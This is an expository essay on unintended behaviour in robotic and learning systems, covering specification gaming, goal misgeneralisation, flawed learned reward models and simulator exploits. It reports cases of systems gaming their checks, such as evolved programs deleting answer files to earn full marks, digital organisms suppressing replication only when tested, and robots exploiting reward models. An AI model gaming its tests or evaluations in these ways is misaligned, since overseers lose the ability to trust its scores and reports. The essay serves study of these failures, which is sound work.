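# Unintended behaviour in multi-agent and robotic systems, and exploration without a fixed goal

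## The designer's aim, the written goal and the resulting behaviour

In robotics and artificial intelligence, unintended behaviour is behaviour that the designer neither asked for nor expected. It may be harmful, harmless or useful. It occurs where people build machines by stating a goal and leaving a computer to work out how to reach it. The designer writes the goal as a specification, which is usually a score but can also be a reward or a rule. The computer then tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the score does not affect which behaviours the computer keeps.

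*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. The robot might discover that it can keep increasing its score by puncturing its own bag, letting the dirt fall out and collecting it again, so the floor would never be clean.

Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels of objective. The *ideal objective* is what the designer has in mind, here a clean floor and an unbroken vase, though few designers would think to mention the vase. The *explicit incentive* is what the algorithm selects for, here the quantity of dirt collected. The *agent incentives* are whatever the trained machine has come to pursue. The punctured bag results from a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, since the robot does exactly what the score rewards but the score stated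 the aim poorly.

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than the written goal. Suppose the designer trains the cleaner only in rooms where the dirt lies along the walls. It may learn to follow walls, and it will then follow them even in a room with all the dirt in the middle, although the score never rewarded wall-following itself.

Biological evolution has all three levels, if we suppose that someone set it up to produce intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to become intelligent. Humans evolved incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which had helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

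### Search, training and bodies

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidates with random changes and keeps those that a selection rule favours. The rule is usually a fitness function, which scores each candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, explains the method with a legged robot that has to walk. The candidates are controllers, the programs or neural networks that turn the robot's sensor readings into movements. The fitness function measures how far the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm runs each controller on the robot, breeds together those that travelled farthest, much as a horse breeder selects for speed, and repeats the process with their offspring.

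Evolution in a computer can also work without a fitness function. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves persist. This is an open-ended search, a process meant to keep producing new and varied results with no final target.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Instead of breeding new agents, the training procedure adjusts the existing one so that actions that brought reward become more likely. Here too, the designer supplies a numerical score but no instructions for earning it. This is the main attraction of both methods, because hardly anyone could write out by hand the joint movements of a good walk.

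Many of these agents are embodied systems, which have a real or simulated body, so their behaviour depends on physics as well as on the controller. The same controller will produce different gaits on carpet and ice. A multi-agent system is several agents acting in one environment, each on its own information, such as warehouse robots that can each sense only the few metres around them.

### A correct score and a wrong goal

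The third level of objective matters because an agent can learn to score well on a correct reward and still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so the reward matches what the designers want. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had produced the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of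 the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, so claims about what it "pursues" need some care. On their definition, a goal has misgeneralised when an agent trained on reward R collects little of R in a new environment but still acts capably, as though it were maximising some other reward R′. More than one R′ may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end of each level" until further experiments favoured "go right". In another of their tests, even the intended goal was unclear. An agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and when the maze held a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about lines or about yellow, which cannot be determined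 from the training reward.

Such acquired goals seem fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some had one goal throughout and others switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had not faced in training, and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairings of 24 objects. A single rating per object, similar to a chess rating, predicted which object agents more often reached first in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the ratings.

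Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even when the second goal lacked the preferred feature. The last score a designer writes therefore does not alone determine what the agent pursues. In these mazes agents usually favoured shape over colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so neither experiment is a safe basis for predicting which feature a different agent will favour.

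The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives current terms for both gaps. Goal misspecification means that the written goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, and goal misgeneralisation means that the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the second term to any learning system, but adds the condition that the system must still have the abilities the intended goal requires. A robot that walks steadily to the wrong place in an unfamiliar room has misgeneralised, whereas one that falls over has only failed. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced the idea of agent incentives for agents that can themselves learn, but it seems to apply more widely, because the gap also appeared in the CoinRun agent, which got no training on the moved coins.

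### Emergent behaviour and unintended behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from the interaction of parts and isn't written into any of them. Vega and Nowzari (2025) give a very simple example in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. Each robot drives forward at constant speed and has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is in view. The robot turns as sharply as it can in one direction when it detects another robot, and in the opposite direction when it doesn't. Under the right conditions, the robots settle into a shared ring and circle around it, although nothing in their rule specifies a ring.

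Neither "emergent" nor "unintended" implies the other, though people often conflate the two. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path, so he simulated the birds individually and let the flock's motion emerge from their combined behaviour. The flocking was emergent, but it was also what he intended to produce. Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014), in *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, got 1,024 simple robots to assemble into complex shapes through local interactions. The Conversation lists a star, a wrench and the letter "k" among the results. This is a less pure case of emergence, since the designers supplied the shape in advance, but the outcome was clearly intended.

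Conversely, behaviour can be unintended without emerging from a group. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a single robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead.

A robot arm is itself a collection of joints and motors, so whether its behaviour counts as emergent depends heavily on where one draws the boundaries. Vega and Nowzari hold that emergence requires more than one component, but that the number of components depends on how closely one looks and how much one includes.

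They illustrate this with six dots moving round a circle. The dots may be points on one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, in which case nothing has emerged. The dots may also be separate objects carried along by the same outside force, robots reacting to each other, or robots with a controller built specially to form circles. Their positions over time are identical in every case, so two people watching can disagree about whether emergence has occurred, depending on what they know about how the system works inside. Engineers, for example, tend to see a drone light show as a swarm, while biologists, who care more about how the pattern came about, tend not to.

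### Why a program can surprise its author

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. They treat it as part of the experimenter's experience, so the same run of a program may surprise one person but not another. Hindsight makes surprise harder to judge, because people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was.

The author of a program can be surprised by what it does, even though its instructions are unambiguous and the author has read them all. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, quoted in *The Machine as Data* (2015), asked whether a designer's surprise comes from a shortcoming in the analysis "or because of something else". Some of it surely does come from poor analysis. But Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without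 running them, even if they know every instruction.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine two robots to show what surprise means for an engineer. The first is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. The engineer who lays the lines knows where the cart will go, and any surprise would be a defect. The second robot collects rubbish from the floor at night, using a controller produced by an evolutionary algorithm. It clears 72% of the items, and the client is delighted. Its designer cannot fully explain its strange trajectories in terms of sensors and motors, and continues to be surprised by the robot even though it works.

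Ronald and Sipper treat this lasting surprise as part of what emergence means. Under their test, behaviour is emergent when a designer describes the local interactions in one language, an observer describes the overall behaviour in another, and the link between the two is not obvious to the observer. A single rubbish robot meets this test.

The problem with the test is that behaviour stops counting as emergent as engineers gain experience with it, which Ronald and Sipper accept. It seems better to separate "emergent" from "unintended". Reynolds's flock came from the interaction of its birds, however well he understood it. But calling behaviour unintended has to involve a person, because it means comparing what a machine did with what somebody wanted and foresaw.

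### Unexpected and unacceptable

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is good. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum with the flipped Lego block at one end. At the other end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In both cases the system found an unfamiliar way of doing well by its specification, but only the Go specification matched what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Somebody testing a learning algorithm might even welcome the flipped block as a sign that the algorithm is good at finding reward.

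Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction, noting that an unfamiliar strategy may satisfy both the written criterion and everything the designer required. They also define more exactly when a written goal is defective. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, H(π) its value by the designer's own standards, and S(π) its score on the written goal. If S(π) = aH(π) + b for every policy, with a greater than zero, both measures rank the policies identically, so the top scorer is still the policy the designer would have picked. The goal is defective when the designer would reject at least one top-scoring policy, such as puncturing the bag.

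A small error in the score is tolerable if it is small for every available policy. Suppose S and H never differ by more than ε for any of these policies. The designer's favourite policy then scores at least its true value minus ε. The top-scoring policy scores at least as much as that, and its own true value is at most ε below its score. Its true value is therefore at most 2ε below that of the designer's favourite. However, designers check the score against the behaviours they have thought of, and a search can find behaviours they have not thought of, where the error may be much larger. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot is unlikely to have compared dirt collected with cleanliness for a robot that empties its own bag.

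A high score does not prove that the robot did the job. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system can act unexpectedly without having acquired a different goal. The action may result from a fault in the specification, the learning or the execution, and sometimes there is no fault.

Two questions remain. The first is how unintended behaviour arises, in single machines and in groups, and why the written goal so often fails to record the designer's aim. The second is whether designers would do better to explore what a system can do without a fixed goal, given that Ecoffet and colleagues suspect such a search is harder to control than one with a target.

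## Scores that are met while the aim is missed

A score usually measures something simpler than what the designer wants. Someone who wants a robot to walk may measure its speed, because speed is easy to compute and walking produces it. But a tall body can also produce speed just by falling over. Walking requires a body to move several joints in the right order while keeping its balance, so random changes are likely to produce a tall body long before they produce a gait. A score that counts only speed will favour the tall body as soon as it appears.

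Lehman and colleagues make the same point about evolutionary algorithms in general: exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the outcome the experimenter wanted. They connect this with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, according to which pressure to do well on a measure tends to corrupt the measure. If a government judges schools by exam results, for example, teachers will teach to the exam, and the results will reveal less about what pupils know. In an evolutionary algorithm, selection creates this pressure, so the measure can be corrupted without anyone intending it.

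Many of the best-known cases come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. They sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers whose stories they chose became co-authors. The collection is good evidence that scores fail in this way, and of how they fail, since the people telling the stories ran the experiments. It doesn't show how often scores fail, because nobody counted the experiments in which the score worked, people with a good story were presumably more likely to write in, and the organisers then picked the best. Lehman and colleagues believe that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but this is an impression. They suggest a survey to measure how common surprise is, though it would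 also rely on researchers' own reports.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, changing both their bodies, which were made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that turned their joints. To get creatures that moved over land, he scored each one on its average ground speed during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movements. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. A tall body starts with potential energy, which a fall converts into speed. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before he measured its movement.

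Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally one was a tall tower that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This change seems sensible, because a motionless tower's lowest block stays on the ground, so the tower scores nothing.

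Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Observation showed that each had a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air without a jump.

A made-up example shows why this scores so well. Suppose the pole is 100 cm long and almost weightless, with a head nine times as heavy as the foot. The creature's centre of gravity is then 90 cm above the ground when it stands upright. When it has toppled and its head rests on the ground, with the pole sloping up at 45 degrees, the foot is 100 × sin 45°, or about 71 cm, above the ground.

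| Creature | Score on centre of gravity | Score on lowest block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | about 15 cm | 7 cm |
| 100 cm tower, stands still | 90 cm | 0 cm |
| 100 cm tower, tips over | 90 cm | about 71 cm |

The tipping creature doesn't need strong joints either. A jumper has to lift its whole weight, but the tipping creature's heavy head falls 100 cm while its light foot rises 71 cm, so the fall releases over twelve times the energy needed to raise the foot. Sims's settling period would probably have closed this loophole too, because the pole would have fallen before scoring began.

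### Passing the test

Software engineers know that code can pass a test without doing its job. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. A user writes a set of tests, and the more tests a candidate program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

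In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with the correct answers, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring function to give full marks to that program and all the others. A third project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. In each case, the researchers eventually got working repairs by rewriting the score or forbidding certain actions.

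Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms could also speed up their own copying by performing certain tasks, which made the results harder to interpret, so he tried to stop copying speeds from improving. He needed three versions of a test to do this. In the first version, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

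Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They therefore appeared not to replicate in the test, but copied quickly in the main environment. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

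The test deleted any mutant that copied fast during it, so the only fast copiers left were those that happened to copy slowly when tested. Lehman and colleagues describe these organisms as playing dead, but the organisms did not need to know that they were being tested.

### What the designer leaves out

A small omission in a specification can let a robot earn its reward without doing the task. In work by Popov and colleagues in 2017, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. If the two blocks are equally tall, this raises the bottom face exactly as far as stacking would. Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that a fuller specification would add, both obvious once someone has seen the flipped block: the red block's top face must be above its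 bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face.

Some requirements are left out because an expert would never think to mention them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved optical system that performed twice as well as designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

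Krakovna and colleagues conclude from such cases that the same slightly faulty score can give worse results with a better learning algorithm. A strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole, whereas a weak one may never find it and may end up doing something close to what the designer wanted. Designers therefore need to specify their aims more exactly as algorithms improve.

Goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal, needs a different remedy. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it shared its world with an expert that always visited them correctly, so following the expert earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The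 agent followed the anti-expert and kept receiving negative reward, even though it could observe this.

The sphere agent received negative reward for its behaviour, as its designers would have wanted, whereas the arm that flipped the block received high reward for behaviour its designers did not want. Rewriting the reward would therefore not help the sphere agent. Training it alongside some unreliable experts probably would, much as moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent.

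Shah and colleagues also found the effect in Gopher, a language model. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

### Language models as authors of the reward

All these cases are at least four years old, and most are much older. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem has changed more than it has shrunk. Designers now write fewer robot rewards by hand. They can have a language model write the reward as code, or use a trained model to monitor the robot and score it. Each approach prevents some of the old mistakes but adds a new step where the specification can go wrong.

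*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI models write for the physical world, describes Eureka, an influential system that uses a language model to write rewards for training robots. The model writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a simulated robot with each one and gives the training statistics back to the model, which revises its code. Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments, as measured by the scores that those environments use.

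The old failures still occur. Li and colleagues mention a generated reward that was meant to make a robot fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold the chair, and a reward search that produced pushing when the task was to pick up an object. They also describe a filleting task in which a model put the uncut fish into the target pan. The program that checked the result gave no reward, so a well-made check can catch this kind of failure.

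*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether higher scores mean better behaviour. The paper compares six published methods for automatic reward design across four groups of simulated tasks. Each task has a reference reward, hidden from the language model, that the researchers use to judge the trained robot. Two of the authors then watched recordings and rated how fully and how naturally each robot had done the task.

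On standard robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, the raters' judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. The correlation fell to 0.36 on tasks that assist a patient and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Of 67 policies trained on the humanoid tasks of walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

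Bhamidipaty and colleagues wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned a comparable reference reward. The reference reward therefore has loopholes, and the language models may not be the cause of the strange walking. Several of the methods also use the benchmark score to choose which generated reward to keep, so a loophole in the benchmark can shape the reward even if nobody wrote it in.

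There were only two raters, and both knew what the study was about. It is also debatable whether a humanoid that flails across a room has missed the aim if the aim was only to get across. In general, the raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion, although 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on the humanoid tasks were zero. The 3-kilonewton force of the scratch does not depend on anyone's judgement.

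Bhamidipaty and colleagues hypothesize that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as these methods get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' argument about stronger algorithms, but I know of no count that would settle the question.

One response is to examine the robot's behaviour as well as the statistics when revising a reward. Eureka uses only statistics, such as the average of each reward component. *RDA* (2026) adds an analysis of images of the trained behaviour. Li and colleagues report that this raised agreement with the task instruction on humanoid tasks from 0.47 to 0.70. However, another AI model judged that agreement, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found visual judgement least reliable on humanoid tasks.

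A language model can also err in the opposite direction, by guarding against so many loopholes that the robot may never learn the task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a reward that the language model Claude wrote for a walking humanoid. Leaving out the penalties, it is

r = 3.5 · tanh(v) · u · h + 1.0u + 0.8h + 0.5z

where v is forward speed and u, h and z measure how upright the robot is, how well it faces forward and whether it is at the right height. The full version subtracts up to 8 points for ending the attempt early, among other penalties. Suppose u, h and z run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still then earns 2.3 at every step. A beginner that lurches forward at a speed of 0.2, with all three measures at 0.5, earns about 1.3 before penalties. Early in training, then, standing still pays better than trying to walk. A successful reward for the same robot simply added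 forward speed as a separate term.

It is also hard to pick the best of several generated rewards early in training. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained robot policy, trained each copy briefly with a different reward and compared the results. On a cabinet-opening task, the rankings were unreliable while the policy was still weak, and a reward that helped a weak policy could later do worse than one closer to the real task.

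### Models that watch the robot

A learned reward model takes camera images and an instruction and returns a score. The designer then doesn't have to write a formula for every task, but the model can be wrong about what the images show. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem from 2017. A simulated hand that learned from human ratings hovered between the camera and an object, so that it looked to the rater as if the hand were grasping the object.

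Current models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for reasoning about robots, gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it. The model also gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as intended. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained only on such a model's scores for a nut-assembly task earned steadily higher predicted reward but never completed the task.

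Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% of the time for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. All three gave high scores to a robot that knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid. Tian and colleagues blame these errors on a shortage of failures in the training data, since robotics researchers mostly keep and publish successful runs. Showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people.

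In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos. The best final scores were good enough to sort whole attempts, but the moment-by-moment scores tracked the robot's progress through its motions more closely than the state of the task. No evaluator gave a warning when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

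### Better at the task and worse at the same time

A robot's success rate can keep rising even when its reward is faulty. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from a reward model called Robometer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but cases in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

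The training method rewards high scores but penalises departures from the robot's initial behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an attempt τ, r(τ) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training would give τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β). When the penalty is strong enough that training changes the behaviour only slightly, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. That overall average was only 0.32, because the robot achieved very little in most failed attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both became more common.

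Robometer had nevertheless passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These cases made up only about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure. Robometer had apparently learned to recognise drawer-opening without learning which drawer the instruction meant. This case combines the two kinds of failure, since the reward model learned the wrong criterion and the robot then exploited that mistake.

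The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after it, although the size of the increase is uncertain because each condition had only 120 trials. In a separate simulated task, where the goal was to stack a red cube, the share of attempts that stacked a decoy rose from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the cubes but did not rise in two others, as Luo and colleagues had predicted before training.

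To fix this, they copied the simulator's state after each attempt, returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and had Robometer score the re-rendered images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit, and wrong-drawer failures stayed near their original level while successes rose by 14.1 points. A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged other drawers.

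By the same reasoning, designers can check a reward model before training. They record some attempts by the untrained robot, label them, and see whether the reward model scores an unwanted outcome above the attempts it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies and needed at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But designers have to name the unwanted outcome first, so Sims could have run this check on his creatures only if he had already thought of falling over.

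## Flaws in simulators and overlooked physics

Karl Sims, whose creatures fell over instead of walking, also evolved creatures to swim. Some twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly and swam at speeds no real body could reach. The program that calculated their movement was adding energy that had no source, so a better scoring rule would not have prevented the behaviour.

Researchers put up with flawed simulators because trials on real robots are slow. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, repeat an estimate by the roboticists Mataric and Cliff for a problem with five parameters, each tested at four values, which gives 1,024 combinations. At 15 seconds per trial, testing one candidate on all of them takes more than four hours, so 100 generations of 100 candidates would take roughly five years. Mataric and Cliff admit that the example is exaggerated, but slow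 trials are a real problem. A simulator often runs much faster than real time, but it never matches the world exactly. An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including movements that do so only because of the mismatch.

### Energy from nowhere

A simulator can't calculate motion continuously, so it advances in small time steps. Sims first used the Euler method, the simplest way to do this. At the start of each step, the program calculates how fast each part of the body is moving and how strongly it is accelerating, and treats both as constant until the step ends. This is nearly accurate for a slow limb, but a twitching limb changes speed a good deal within one step, so the program moves it too far each time. Lehman and colleagues report that the method worked well for typical motion but its errors could accumulate when creatures moved fast.

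A weight bouncing on a spring without friction illustrates the problem. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, w the angular frequency of the bouncing (in radians per second) and dt the length of a time step. The spring accelerates the weight by −w²x, so the Euler method gives

new x = x + v · dt

new v = v − w²x · dt

The weight's energy, per unit of mass, is ½(v² + w²x²). When we put in the new values, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

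new energy = old energy × (1 + (w · dt)²)

A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy for ever. The simulated one gains some at every step, and the gain depends on how fast it bounces:

| w · dt | Energy gained per step | Energy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the original |
| 0.1 | 1% | about 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 4% | about 50 times |

In the middle row, 100 steps cover fewer than two full bounces. Sims's creatures had joints and moved through water that resisted them, so these figures don't describe them. But the figures show how a flaw that nobody would notice in ordinary swimming could give fast twitching an advantage.

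When Sims evolved creatures to jump, he found a second flaw, in the code that handled collisions. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air. Once he fixed such flaws, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots, whose simulated bodies consisted of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used long time steps for robots with few cells and short steps for those with many, which it treated as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long step, their lowest cells could move from above the ground to inside it without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, which gave the robot energy and made it vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

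Suppose a cell is falling at one metre per second. It can sink up to 1 mm into the ground before the program detects the contact if the time step is a thousandth of a second, and up to 1 cm if the step is a hundredth of a second. If the program pushes back like a compressed spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can return 100 times as much. A real foot would lose that energy compressing the ground as it sank, but the simulated cell loses none on the way in, so the push gives it extra energy.

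Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size of the robots, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator's time step was set. Someone who saw the evolved bodies but not how they moved might have concluded that very small soft robots are the fastest.

### Scores that look too good, and scores that look normal

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a smooth halt. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

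He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software was braking so violently that the force became too large a number for the program to store, so it rolled over to zero. If the largest number the program could hold were 65,535, for example, it would record a force of 65,536 as 0. Landings with low forces scored well because they were presumed safe for the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart got a perfect score.

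Feldt was suspicious because the results were too good too soon, but there isn't always such a warning. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a research group at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who evolved virtual soft robots with a standard algorithm. The best score started low, rose over the generations and levelled off, as the supervisor would expect from an algorithm that was working well. But the supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post recommends always looking at the result as well as the score, and adds that this is easier for robots than for problems with nothing to watch.

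Fixing one flaw in a simulator may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the algorithm produced results with excellent energies that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model was presumably accurate for the arrangements physicists normally study, but nothing restricted the search to those.

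Whether an exploit matters depends on what the program is for. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert, and it found a way to finish the first level without the game moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers had not known about the bug. Q*bert isn't a model of anything else, so the exploit works where the agent was supposed to score points and only spoils the game as a test of skill. Feldt's software was meant for real aircraft, so it had to work outside the simulator.

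Lehman and colleagues call one benefit of these exploits "unintended debugging", since each reveals a fault that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator. Feldt's overflow led him to theorise about deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Removing the simulator eliminates its bugs and also opens the search to all physical effects, including those that designers normally ignore. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic case.

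He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired from a computer. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells in a corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task impossible. It is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the signals repeat about 100,000 times more slowly.

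Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the wiring and function of the cells. Thompson's computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order and measured its average output. The score was the difference between the average outputs for the slow and fast tones. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

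Even here, the score had a loophole at first. The measuring instrument gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a small score without doing anything useful. Evolution got stuck on such circuits, so Thompson weighted the readings to make a plain copy score zero. His weights imply that the instrument's error was less than 1%.

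After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then held cells at a constant value to see which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 of the 100 mattered, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit fail badly, although no other cell used its output as an input. He suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

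His explanation applies well beyond circuits. Human engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, because otherwise they could not calculate what the whole will do. Digital designers, for instance, treat every gate as either on or off, although a gate is really a group of transistors that can take voltages in between. The evolutionary algorithm measured results instead of calculating them in advance, so it did not need these restrictions. The evolved circuit could use physical effects that a designer would have ruled out, and it probably needed less silicon than a conventional design.

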